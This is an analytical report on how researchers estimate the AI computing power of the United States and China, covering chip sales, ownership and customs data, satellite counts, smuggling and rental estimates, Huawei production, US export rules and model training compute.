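No public register lists the world's AI chips, so analysts estimate each bloc's computing power from company accounts, customs records, lists of known data centres and satellite images. All of these methods show the United States ahead of China, by ratios ranging from 5:1 to roughly 14:1.

### Revenue divided by price

Epoch AI starts with the chip makers' accounts. For Nvidia, the largest, it splits the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing products between chip models, using what executives have told investors, and divides each part by the model's estimated average price. For example, analysts put 2024 sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules for China, at over $12 billion. At $12,000 each, that is about a million chips. But Epoch AI thinks the average price could have been from $10,000 to $15,000,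 so the total could be between 800,000 and 1.2 million chips.

Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so estimates could be off by about 15% even for the best-documented company. One difficulty is that Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of its revenue pays for other components.

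Huawei's numbers are much less certain because they come from outside analysts. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists estimates of Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend AI chips ranging from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). It uses a figure close to the higher estimate because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail and the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

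Sales figures include chips that are not yet running. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and installing them in a data centre can take months more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, of which only 12 to 16 million were running. Sales figures also don't show which country a chip ended up in.

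### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

At its peak, an H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Nvidia's older A100 performs 624 trillion, so it counts as 624 / 1,980 = 0.32 H100e.

Huawei's best-selling chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has no published 8-bit speed. Epoch AI assumes a speed of 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations a second, about twice the chip's 16-bit speed, which is the same ratio as for the older 910B. At that speed, one 910C is worth 0.76 to 0.81 H100e, and the 600,000 that Huawei is thought to have produced in 2025 are worth about 460,000 H100e.

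According to Epoch AI, peak speed is a fairly good guide to a chip's value for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Memory size and bandwidth matter more for answering users' requests, because the chip often has to wait for data from memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but is arguably better at serving models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. If ChinaTalk is right, they could serve users at least as well as 1.5 million H100s.

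The connections between chips matter too, since large models run on many chips at once. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. A country's H100e total may therefore understate what it gains by buying the newest chips.

For Huawei's chips, the error probably goes the other way. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, so developers get less useful computing from chips with the same rated speed. Idle chips also distort the totals because they count as much as busy ones. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives a utilisation rate of 71.4% for China's computing facilities, which covers ordinary computing as well as AI.

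### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates each country's share of world sales by assigning the chips to buyers, using company filings, analysts' estimates and reports of large purchases. Some chips are easy to assign. Nearly all H20s went to Chinese companies, for example, and Epoch AI assumes the same of Huawei's chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%, and Google alone owned about a quarter. The full American share must be higher, because companies such as CoreWeave and xAI also own large numbers of chips. Epoch AI groups many of the remaining owners under "Other", which mixes American cloud companies with foreign ones, so the data do not give a share for the EU.

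The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Where the chips went

Customs records show where chips cross borders, whoever owns them. Epoch AI combined these records with data on domestic production and estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. A chip that Microsoft installs in Sweden counts as Swedish under this method but as American under the ownership method.

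Customs records undercount chips because chips often travel inside other goods. According to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, the United States uses about 25% of the world's chips of all kinds but makes only about 10% and reports importing only 3%, so about half of the chips it uses are missing from the records. Analysts can also track shipments of servers, but they must then estimate what is inside. Chips can also be counted twice, because UN data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate, and a chip that passes through Hong Kong is recorded as an export again when it leaves.

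China's share is about twice as large when estimated from customs records as when estimated from ownership. Smuggling may explain part of the gap. Including Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would raise China's share of ownership from just over 5% to 8% or 9%, so the two results would nearly agree if the customs method counts those chips. The customs estimate also covers a later period.

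### Lists of known clusters

An older method is to list every large AI cluster that researchers can find in public documents such as announcements and news reports. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the best-known such inventory, put about 75% of the computing power on its list in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the EU. These shares cover only the clusters that researchers found, but Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites similar figures from Epoch AI, 70% for the United States and 15% for China, as shares of global AI compute.

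Suppose the United States has 80 units of computing power and China has 8. If researchers identify 15 of the American units and 3 of the Chinese ones, their list will show a ratio of 5 to 1 instead of the true 10 to 1. A list like this could also overstate the gap. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charts Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

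The estimates of national shares so far answer different questions:

| Question | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the known clusters? | 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| Where did the chips end up? | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Who owns the chips? | End of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% |
| How much can China use, including smuggled and rented chips? | Around the end of 2025 | not estimated | about 14% |

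The last row comes from ChinaTalk, which estimated the computing power available to China at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of a world total of 20 million. Counting the chips China uses, not just those it owns, nearly triples its share. Much of the increase comes from chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which ChinaTalk associates with Oracle and ByteDance.

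### Lists that count planned sites

Some published rankings contain impossible figures. Voronoi (2025), a data graphics site, lists the United States at 39.6 million H100e, the United Arab Emirates at 23 million and China at 0.4 million. The American figure is about twice the computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The Emirates' 23 million supposedly comes from 188,000 chips, which would make each chip equivalent to more than 120 H100s, while Nvidia's B200, one of the most powerful chips on sale in 2025, is equivalent to about 2.5.

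The most likely explanation is that the totals include unbuilt data centres. Epoch AI's cluster data cover both working and planned sites, and some of the plans run to 2030. Counting them all favours countries that announce large projects publicly. It also makes China's share look smaller, because so little is known about Chinese plans that the Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of future clusters.

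### Counting from satellite images at Horinger

Satellite images let analysts check a site without relying on its owner. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them to estimate the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, northern China.

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building has to remove. So Epoch AI measures the cooling equipment visible in the images and estimates how much power the computers inside could be using, which at Horinger is 170 megawatts. It then works out which chips are probably there, based on company statements and what was available at the time, and divides the power by what those chips and their servers need. At Horinger, this gives about 81,000 H100e, or 2.1 kilowatts for each.

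The satellite images also show roughly when each building began operating, because spinning fans leave coloured streaks in them and cooling towers in use can give off visible water vapour.

| Date of evidence | Building that had started work | Total capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 81,000 |

Epoch AI did not count Building 4 in March 2026 because, although its cooling towers were in place, there was no vapour above them and a crane still stood over the roof. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. The estimate doubled between May and August, so a count based on images only a few months old could have been too low by half.

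Satellites cannot photograph the chips themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that some cooling equipment is indoors, and that smaller data centres may occupy ordinary buildings with no distinguishing features. A national total based on satellite images will therefore miss many small sites.

The estimate also depends on which chips a site is assumed to use. Epoch AI assumes that Horinger uses a mix of 910Cs and older, less efficient 910Bs, and estimates 81,000 H100e from 170 megawatts. For another site in the region, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* assumes only 910Cs and estimates 123,000 H100e from 221 megawatts. At that ratio, Horinger's power would support about 95,000 H100e.

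Epoch AI puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, more than all the chips that Chinese companies had bought through official channels by the end of 2025. The 7% compares only two sites, so it doesn't measure the national gap. Epoch AI also lists a larger Chinese site, the VNET campus, which has 50% more capacity than Horinger. It names ByteDance as the campus's possible owner and user but labels this speculative.

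### How much the leading developers use

A country's total is also a poor guide to how much computing power any one of its AI developers can use for a model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
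| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 31% of all the computing power sold by then, or 38% to 51% of what was in operation, depending on how long installation takes. Epoch AI thinks the true share was probably under half. The rest included computing power for smaller AI companies, image and video generation, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

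The estimate for OpenAI is among the firmer ones because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. The estimate for Google DeepMind is much less certain. Google owned about 5 million H100e, but about half of its AI computing power went to its cloud business, and DeepMind shared the other half with Google's own products.

Developers also can't put all of their computing power into building models. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, which left about 900,000 H100e for research and training. That was between 4% and 5% of the AI computing power sold worldwide, even though the US had around 70% of the world's total and OpenAI probably had more than any other US developer.

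Epoch AI has no matching estimates for Chinese developers. If one Chinese company could use a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimated 2.8 million H100e, it would have 560,000, about a third of OpenAI's total. That gap would be much smaller than the 14-to-1 ratio in ownership, but every other Chinese company would have fewer chips available.

### China's official totals in exaflops

The Chinese government publishes its own count of "intelligent computing capacity" in exaflops, where one exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that the total at the end of June 2026 was 177% higher than a year earlier.

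The announcement does not give the precision of the operations. An H100 runs about half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so the H100-equivalents in this table depend on which precision officials used.

| End of | Official total (exaflops) | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million | 0.4 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |
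| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |

The December figure comes from Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, and the September figure comes from the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*.

The 16-bit reading is more likely, because Tao gives the June 2025 figure as 16-bit and the growth rate that officials announced a year later matches it. A local figure also supports this reading. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* puts the operational capacity of Ulanqab, the area around the VNET campus, at 172 exaflops. That would be about 174,000 H100e at 16 bits but only 87,000 at 8 bits, which is less than the 123,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the VNET campus alone.

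On that reading, China had 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 8% of the world total, between the ownership and customs estimates. But the agreement could be a coincidence, because officials have not published a list of the chips they count. China's official total rose by about 1,400 exaflops in the year to June 2026, or 1.4 million H100e if measured at 16 bits. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest chip maker, produced only about 530,000 H100e in 2025. Imports and other Chinese makers may have supplied the rest, or the official count may include equipment that Epoch AI leaves out.

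Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast from the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur that China will have 2,576.5 exaflops of intelligent computing power in 2026. The 87.9% growth rate implies about 1,370 exaflops for 2025, 14% below the official total.

Comparing China's total with an older world total overstates its share. China's 2.2 million H100e for June 2026 is 11% of the 20 million sold worldwide by December 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so the world total had grown a lot by June.

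## Compute that is hard to see: smuggled, home-made and rented chips

Chinese companies get computing power from legally bought foreign chips, smuggled chips, chips made in China and chips rented in other countries. ChinaTalk estimated each source separately to reach its total of 2.8 million H100e.

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
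| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The upper end of the range for smuggling is seven times the lower end.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute, not counting rented chips. Smuggled chips are diverted from legitimate supply chains and then sold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at both points.

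The supply-side estimate starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or left for China, about 282,000 H100e in total. It then subtracts an allowance for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, and scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, a rate that draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

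The detection rate affects this estimate more than any other input. Suppose that 130,000 H100e of the alleged total reached China. With a detection rate of 25%, the full amount smuggled would be 520,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this method. It would be about 160,000 with a rate of 80% and 1.3 million with a rate of 10%, both of which Epoch AI considers possible.

Two cases make up nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100e, to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, however, they state explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in its data centres.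 The missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100e.

Nobody has shown where Megaspeed's missing chips went. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, conceded that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China but said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed. The Justice Department is still investigating. Clearing Megaspeed would cut the alleged total by 39%. Epoch AI's estimate would fall by less, because it already allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

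For its demand-side estimate of smuggled chips, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips, so sellers advertise and reporters can find them. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and the two high ones give 1.8 million. After adjusting for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, Epoch AI reached a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

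The think tank CNAS (2025) had already used the same approach. Its researchers found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but they considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI blended its two estimates, giving more weight to the first. The estimates overlap, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are not fully independent because both use some of the same cases and news investigations. ChinaTalk's lower median of 452,000 isn't independent either, because it starts from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI's number is higher partly because it counts more chips and partly because it assumes that more of them were Nvidia's powerful Blackwells. New evidence can also change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

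As a separate check, Epoch AI compared the two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce this gap, because a smuggler has to deceive customs officers in Malaysia but not in China. The $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e at the ratio of value to computing power in the Supermicro case.

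The mismatch is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons. If a server travels through Singapore, for example, Malaysia may record Singapore as the destination while China records Malaysia as the origin. Some of these servers may also be in Epoch AI's list of cases, so adding the 180,000 to the 660,000 could count some servers twice.

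Smuggling seems to have continued in 2026. C4ADS (2026), a research non-profit, traced active routes through Southeast Asia and through purchases by universities. But supply seems to fall far short of demand. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips recently sold for $2.8 million in China, nearly five times the roughly $600,000 it costs elsewhere.

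### From silicon to a finished Ascend

The two main parts of an AI chip are the logic die, a piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies that holds data and feeds it to the logic die. For Huawei's Ascend chips, the Chinese foundry SMIC makes the logic dies on silicon wafers, and a memory maker produces and stacks the memory dies. A packaging company then mounts both parts on an interposer, a base with dense wiring that connects them. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to having a finished chip.

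Each step loses some parts to defects, and the losses are highest for large dies. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% good dies at the size of a phone chip (137 square millimetres) would yield only 12% at 800 square millimetres. Huawei's 2025 chip, the 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while those in its successor, the Ascend 950, are about 400. At the defect rate in the example, that change would raise the share of good dies from 18% to 35%. The smaller dies also make the chip weaker, with about half the H100's peak speed.

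Memory is the tighter limit for now. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, just before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Epoch AI therefore starts its estimate of Huawei's 2026 production from the memory available for each kind of chip.

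| Chip | Memory | Units | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

(The last column counts each 950 as 0.5 H100e and each 910C as 0.8.)

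Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with a combined computing power of 23 million H100e. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and the average Nvidia chip has between six and seven times the computing power of the average Huawei chip. Huawei's total output of computing power is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the edges of Epoch AI's intervals. The real difference is probably larger, because Huawei's software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers.

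More than 40% of Huawei's computing power for 2026 depends on foreign memory that will be hard to replace. Epoch AI projects that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. That projection is on the low side because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips like the 950PR, which need no HBM and make up half of Huawei's units for 2026. Huawei's published plans include no further chips of that kind, but the company could change them if memory stays scarce.

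### The case for faster Chinese growth

Chinese memory production is growing quickly from a small base. Epoch AI uses an outside forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for the whole Chinese memory industry, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Even that is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

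Huawei also has ways to get more from weak chips. It plans to link 8,192 of them into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive. Chinese developers can't get enough Nvidia chips, so they have a strong incentive to help improve the software for Huawei's. From 2030 Huawei plans to stack logic dies, which would pack more transistors into each chip without the advanced printing machines that export controls keep out of China. Nvidia will probably have stacked chips two years earlier, made with a better process.

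Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Alibaba and Baidu together should supply about 1 million chips in 2026 and the chip designer Cambricon 300,000, on top of 1.6 million from Huawei. Most of the other companies' chips are much weaker than Huawei's. At the average speeds in ChinaTalk's inventory, the extra 1.3 million chips would add only about 220,000 H100e. That would bring Chinese production to 1.1 million H100e, still under 5% of Nvidia's, although newer models may be faster than those in the inventory.

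China's stock of home-made chips is growing fast, but China can double it in a year and still fall further behind. Huawei's output for 2026 nearly equals all the Chinese-made computing power that ChinaTalk counted up to then, while Nvidia's output for the year is greater than the world's stock at the end of 2025.

### Licensed sales

Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips. The first US controls restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but about the same arithmetic speed as the originals. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought enough of these to equal about 155,000 H100s before the United States restricted them a year later. Nvidia then made the much slower H20, which it sold in China until April 2025.

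In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, began to consider applications to sell the much stronger H200 to China. BIS's *News and Updates* lists the main conditions. An exporter must show that the sale won't reduce supply to American customers, the buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American customers, and that the chips pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff.

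Few H200s reached mainland China at first, because Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible, even though more buyers had licences. China let in the first H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

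On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would count as 600,000 H100e. That is more than all of China's legal imports through 2025, but the figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $12,000 each, the price of the far weaker H20, $2.4 billion would buy only 200,000 chips. Either the 600,000 figure is too high, or most of the chips were sold in other quarters or have not yet been sold. Analysts also have to decide whether chips that a Chinese company owns but cannot bring into the mainland should count toward China's total.

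Chinese companies can also buy some Nvidia products without a licence. Tom's Hardware reports that they bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in 2026. Epoch AI compares one of the strongest such cards to Huawei's 950PR. If every card were that powerful, a million would add about 500,000 H100e, but many are weaker, and the cards mostly suit simpler work. ChinaTalk's inventory does not include these cards.

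### Rented chips

There is no public figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Cloud companies do not publish customer lists, and ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones what share of their capacity served Chinese firms but got no answer. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but the proposal never took effect. A Chinese company can also rent through an intermediary or from one of many small providers.

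Renting was mostly legal. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese magazine report from August, explains that US export rules covered the movement of goods, so a Chinese customer could send work over the internet to a Malaysian data centre that had bought its chips properly. People in the industry told Caijing that many Chinese companies had settled on training models abroad and running them for users in China. Contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, a hub for this trade, grew from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300.

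ChinaTalk built its estimate of about 1 million H100e from known projects, mainly in Southeast Asia, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones. A single contract can shift such an estimate. Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 Nvidia chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia. If they are Blackwells, which are worth at least 2.5 H100e each, the lease adds up to at least 250,000 H100e, about a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate.

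Rented chips make up a smaller share of China's total in later estimates. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, uses a new model and puts the share at about a fifth, down from more than a third in April. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast 24% for the end of 2026 and 31% for the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. The smaller share doesn't mean that Chinese companies rent less. ChinaTalk now counts about 1.2 million H100e of rented chips suitable for training advanced models, a third of all the computing power China can use for that purpose.

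Chinese companies seem able to use chips rented abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubted this in April because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but training mostly needs fast connections between the chips, which are usually in the same place. Caijing's sources also describe training as the main reason to rent abroad. A study by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes these signs as numerical patterns in the models' published weights. Chinese developers can get Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them, but the patterns cannot show which they did or how many chips they used.

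### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Tencent's lease of 100,000 chips would be more than a hundred times the limit.

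The rule also applies to chips already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission if it starts using installed chips to serve Chinese customers above the limit. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. As recently as May, BIS (2026) had told legitimate data centres that they did not have to stop operating. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports the shipment.

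The restrictions exempt systems that only recommend products or content, and they do not cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify that point. Their legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House passed that bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it has not become law. BIS will decide applications case by case and has not published its criteria, so it could approve many of them.

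The first effects appeared within days. Dell and Supermicro told customers in four Southeast Asian countries that shipments had stopped, according to Sözcü's Turkish-language report *Nvidia'dan kriz yaratacak hamle*, and banks suspended a $500 million loan for a project meant to serve ByteDance. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that Asian providers were looking for American customers and that the rental price of a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October. The price fall is weak evidence of the rule's effect, because prices had begun to drop before the rule.

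The rule could also make rented chips easier to count. Suppliers must now ask foreign data centres whether their customers are Chinese-owned, and a refusal to answer is a warning sign that can block the sale. BIS will therefore receive information that no outside analyst has had, but the rule does not require it to publish a total.

### Working the uncertainty through

If China had 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, including Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled, its legal and home-made chips came to 1.34 million. That is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.36 million for the same two sources. Adding the low smuggling estimate of 290,000 to the 1.34 million gives a total of 1.63 million, and adding the high estimate of 1.6 million gives 2.94 million. The world total stays at 20 million in every case because it covers all chips sold, including smuggled ones.

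The next table adds ChinaTalk's low, median and high estimates of rented chips.

| Smuggling estimate | No rented chips | 0.6 million rented | 1.03 million rented | 1.8 million rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (290,000) | 1.63 million (8%) | 2.23 million (11%) | 2.66 million (13%) | 3.43 million (17%) |
| Median (660,000) | 2.00 million (10%) | 2.60 million (13%) | 3.03 million (15%) | 3.80 million (19%) |
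| High (1.6 million) | 2.94 million (15%) | 3.54 million (18%) | 3.97 million (20%) | 4.74 million (24%) |

The corners of the table are unlikely, since each requires two estimates to be at the edge of their ranges at once. The table also treats the numbers of legal and home-made chips as certain. Chinese production could be about 340,000 H100e lower than ChinaTalk's median, which would matter nearly as much as replacing the median smuggling estimate with the low one. On the high side, smuggling and renting matter far more than Chinese production.

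When Chinese companies rent American-owned chips, the ratio between the two countries shrinks because China can use more computing power and the United States has less left. If American companies own 14 million H100e, or 70% of the world total, they have seven times as much as China's 2 million. If Chinese companies rent 1.03 million of these, China can use 3.03 million and the United States has 12.97 million left, so the ratio drops to 4.3. The actual change would be smaller, since some of the rented chips belong to companies in other countries. If the November rule stopped all such renting, no chips would change owners, but the ratio would return to 7.

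## Why much less compute has not meant a much longer lag

China has perhaps a seventh of the computing power of the United States, yet its best models trailed by an average of six to seven months on the ECI in 2026. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) cites an estimate that frontier training compute grows four to five times a year. At that pace, American developers were using a seventh of today's training compute 15 to 17 months ago, so China would be that far behind if capability depended only on compute.

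That conversion assumes that each model's compute follows its country's stock of chips, and that progress comes only from extra compute. Estimates for individual models cast doubt on both assumptions.

### Estimating the compute behind one model

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", networks divided into many parts, with each token passing through only a few of them. The rule of six operations per parameter per token, used earlier for Llama 2, therefore applies only to the parameters in those few parts, called the active parameters. Each one takes about two operations per token to produce the model's output, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter during training.

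DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the training compute was about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10²⁴. Counting all 671 billion parameters would have given an answer 18 times too high.

The rule covers only the main training run, not failed runs, experiments or producing training data. The $5.6 million training cost DeepSeek gave for V3 also covers only the final run.

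Epoch AI labels each estimate by confidence. According to its field guide, a "Confident" figure has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of ten, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of thirty. Most closed American models in its December 2025 table have no estimate because their developers keep the necessary figures secret. For a few, Epoch AI makes a speculative estimate from indirect evidence, such as the size of the company's data centres. The labels depend on openness, not nationality: Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max is also "Speculative", while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is "Confident".

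### A hundred times the compute for two points

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 125.8 |
| Grok 3 | xAI (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
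| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.6 |
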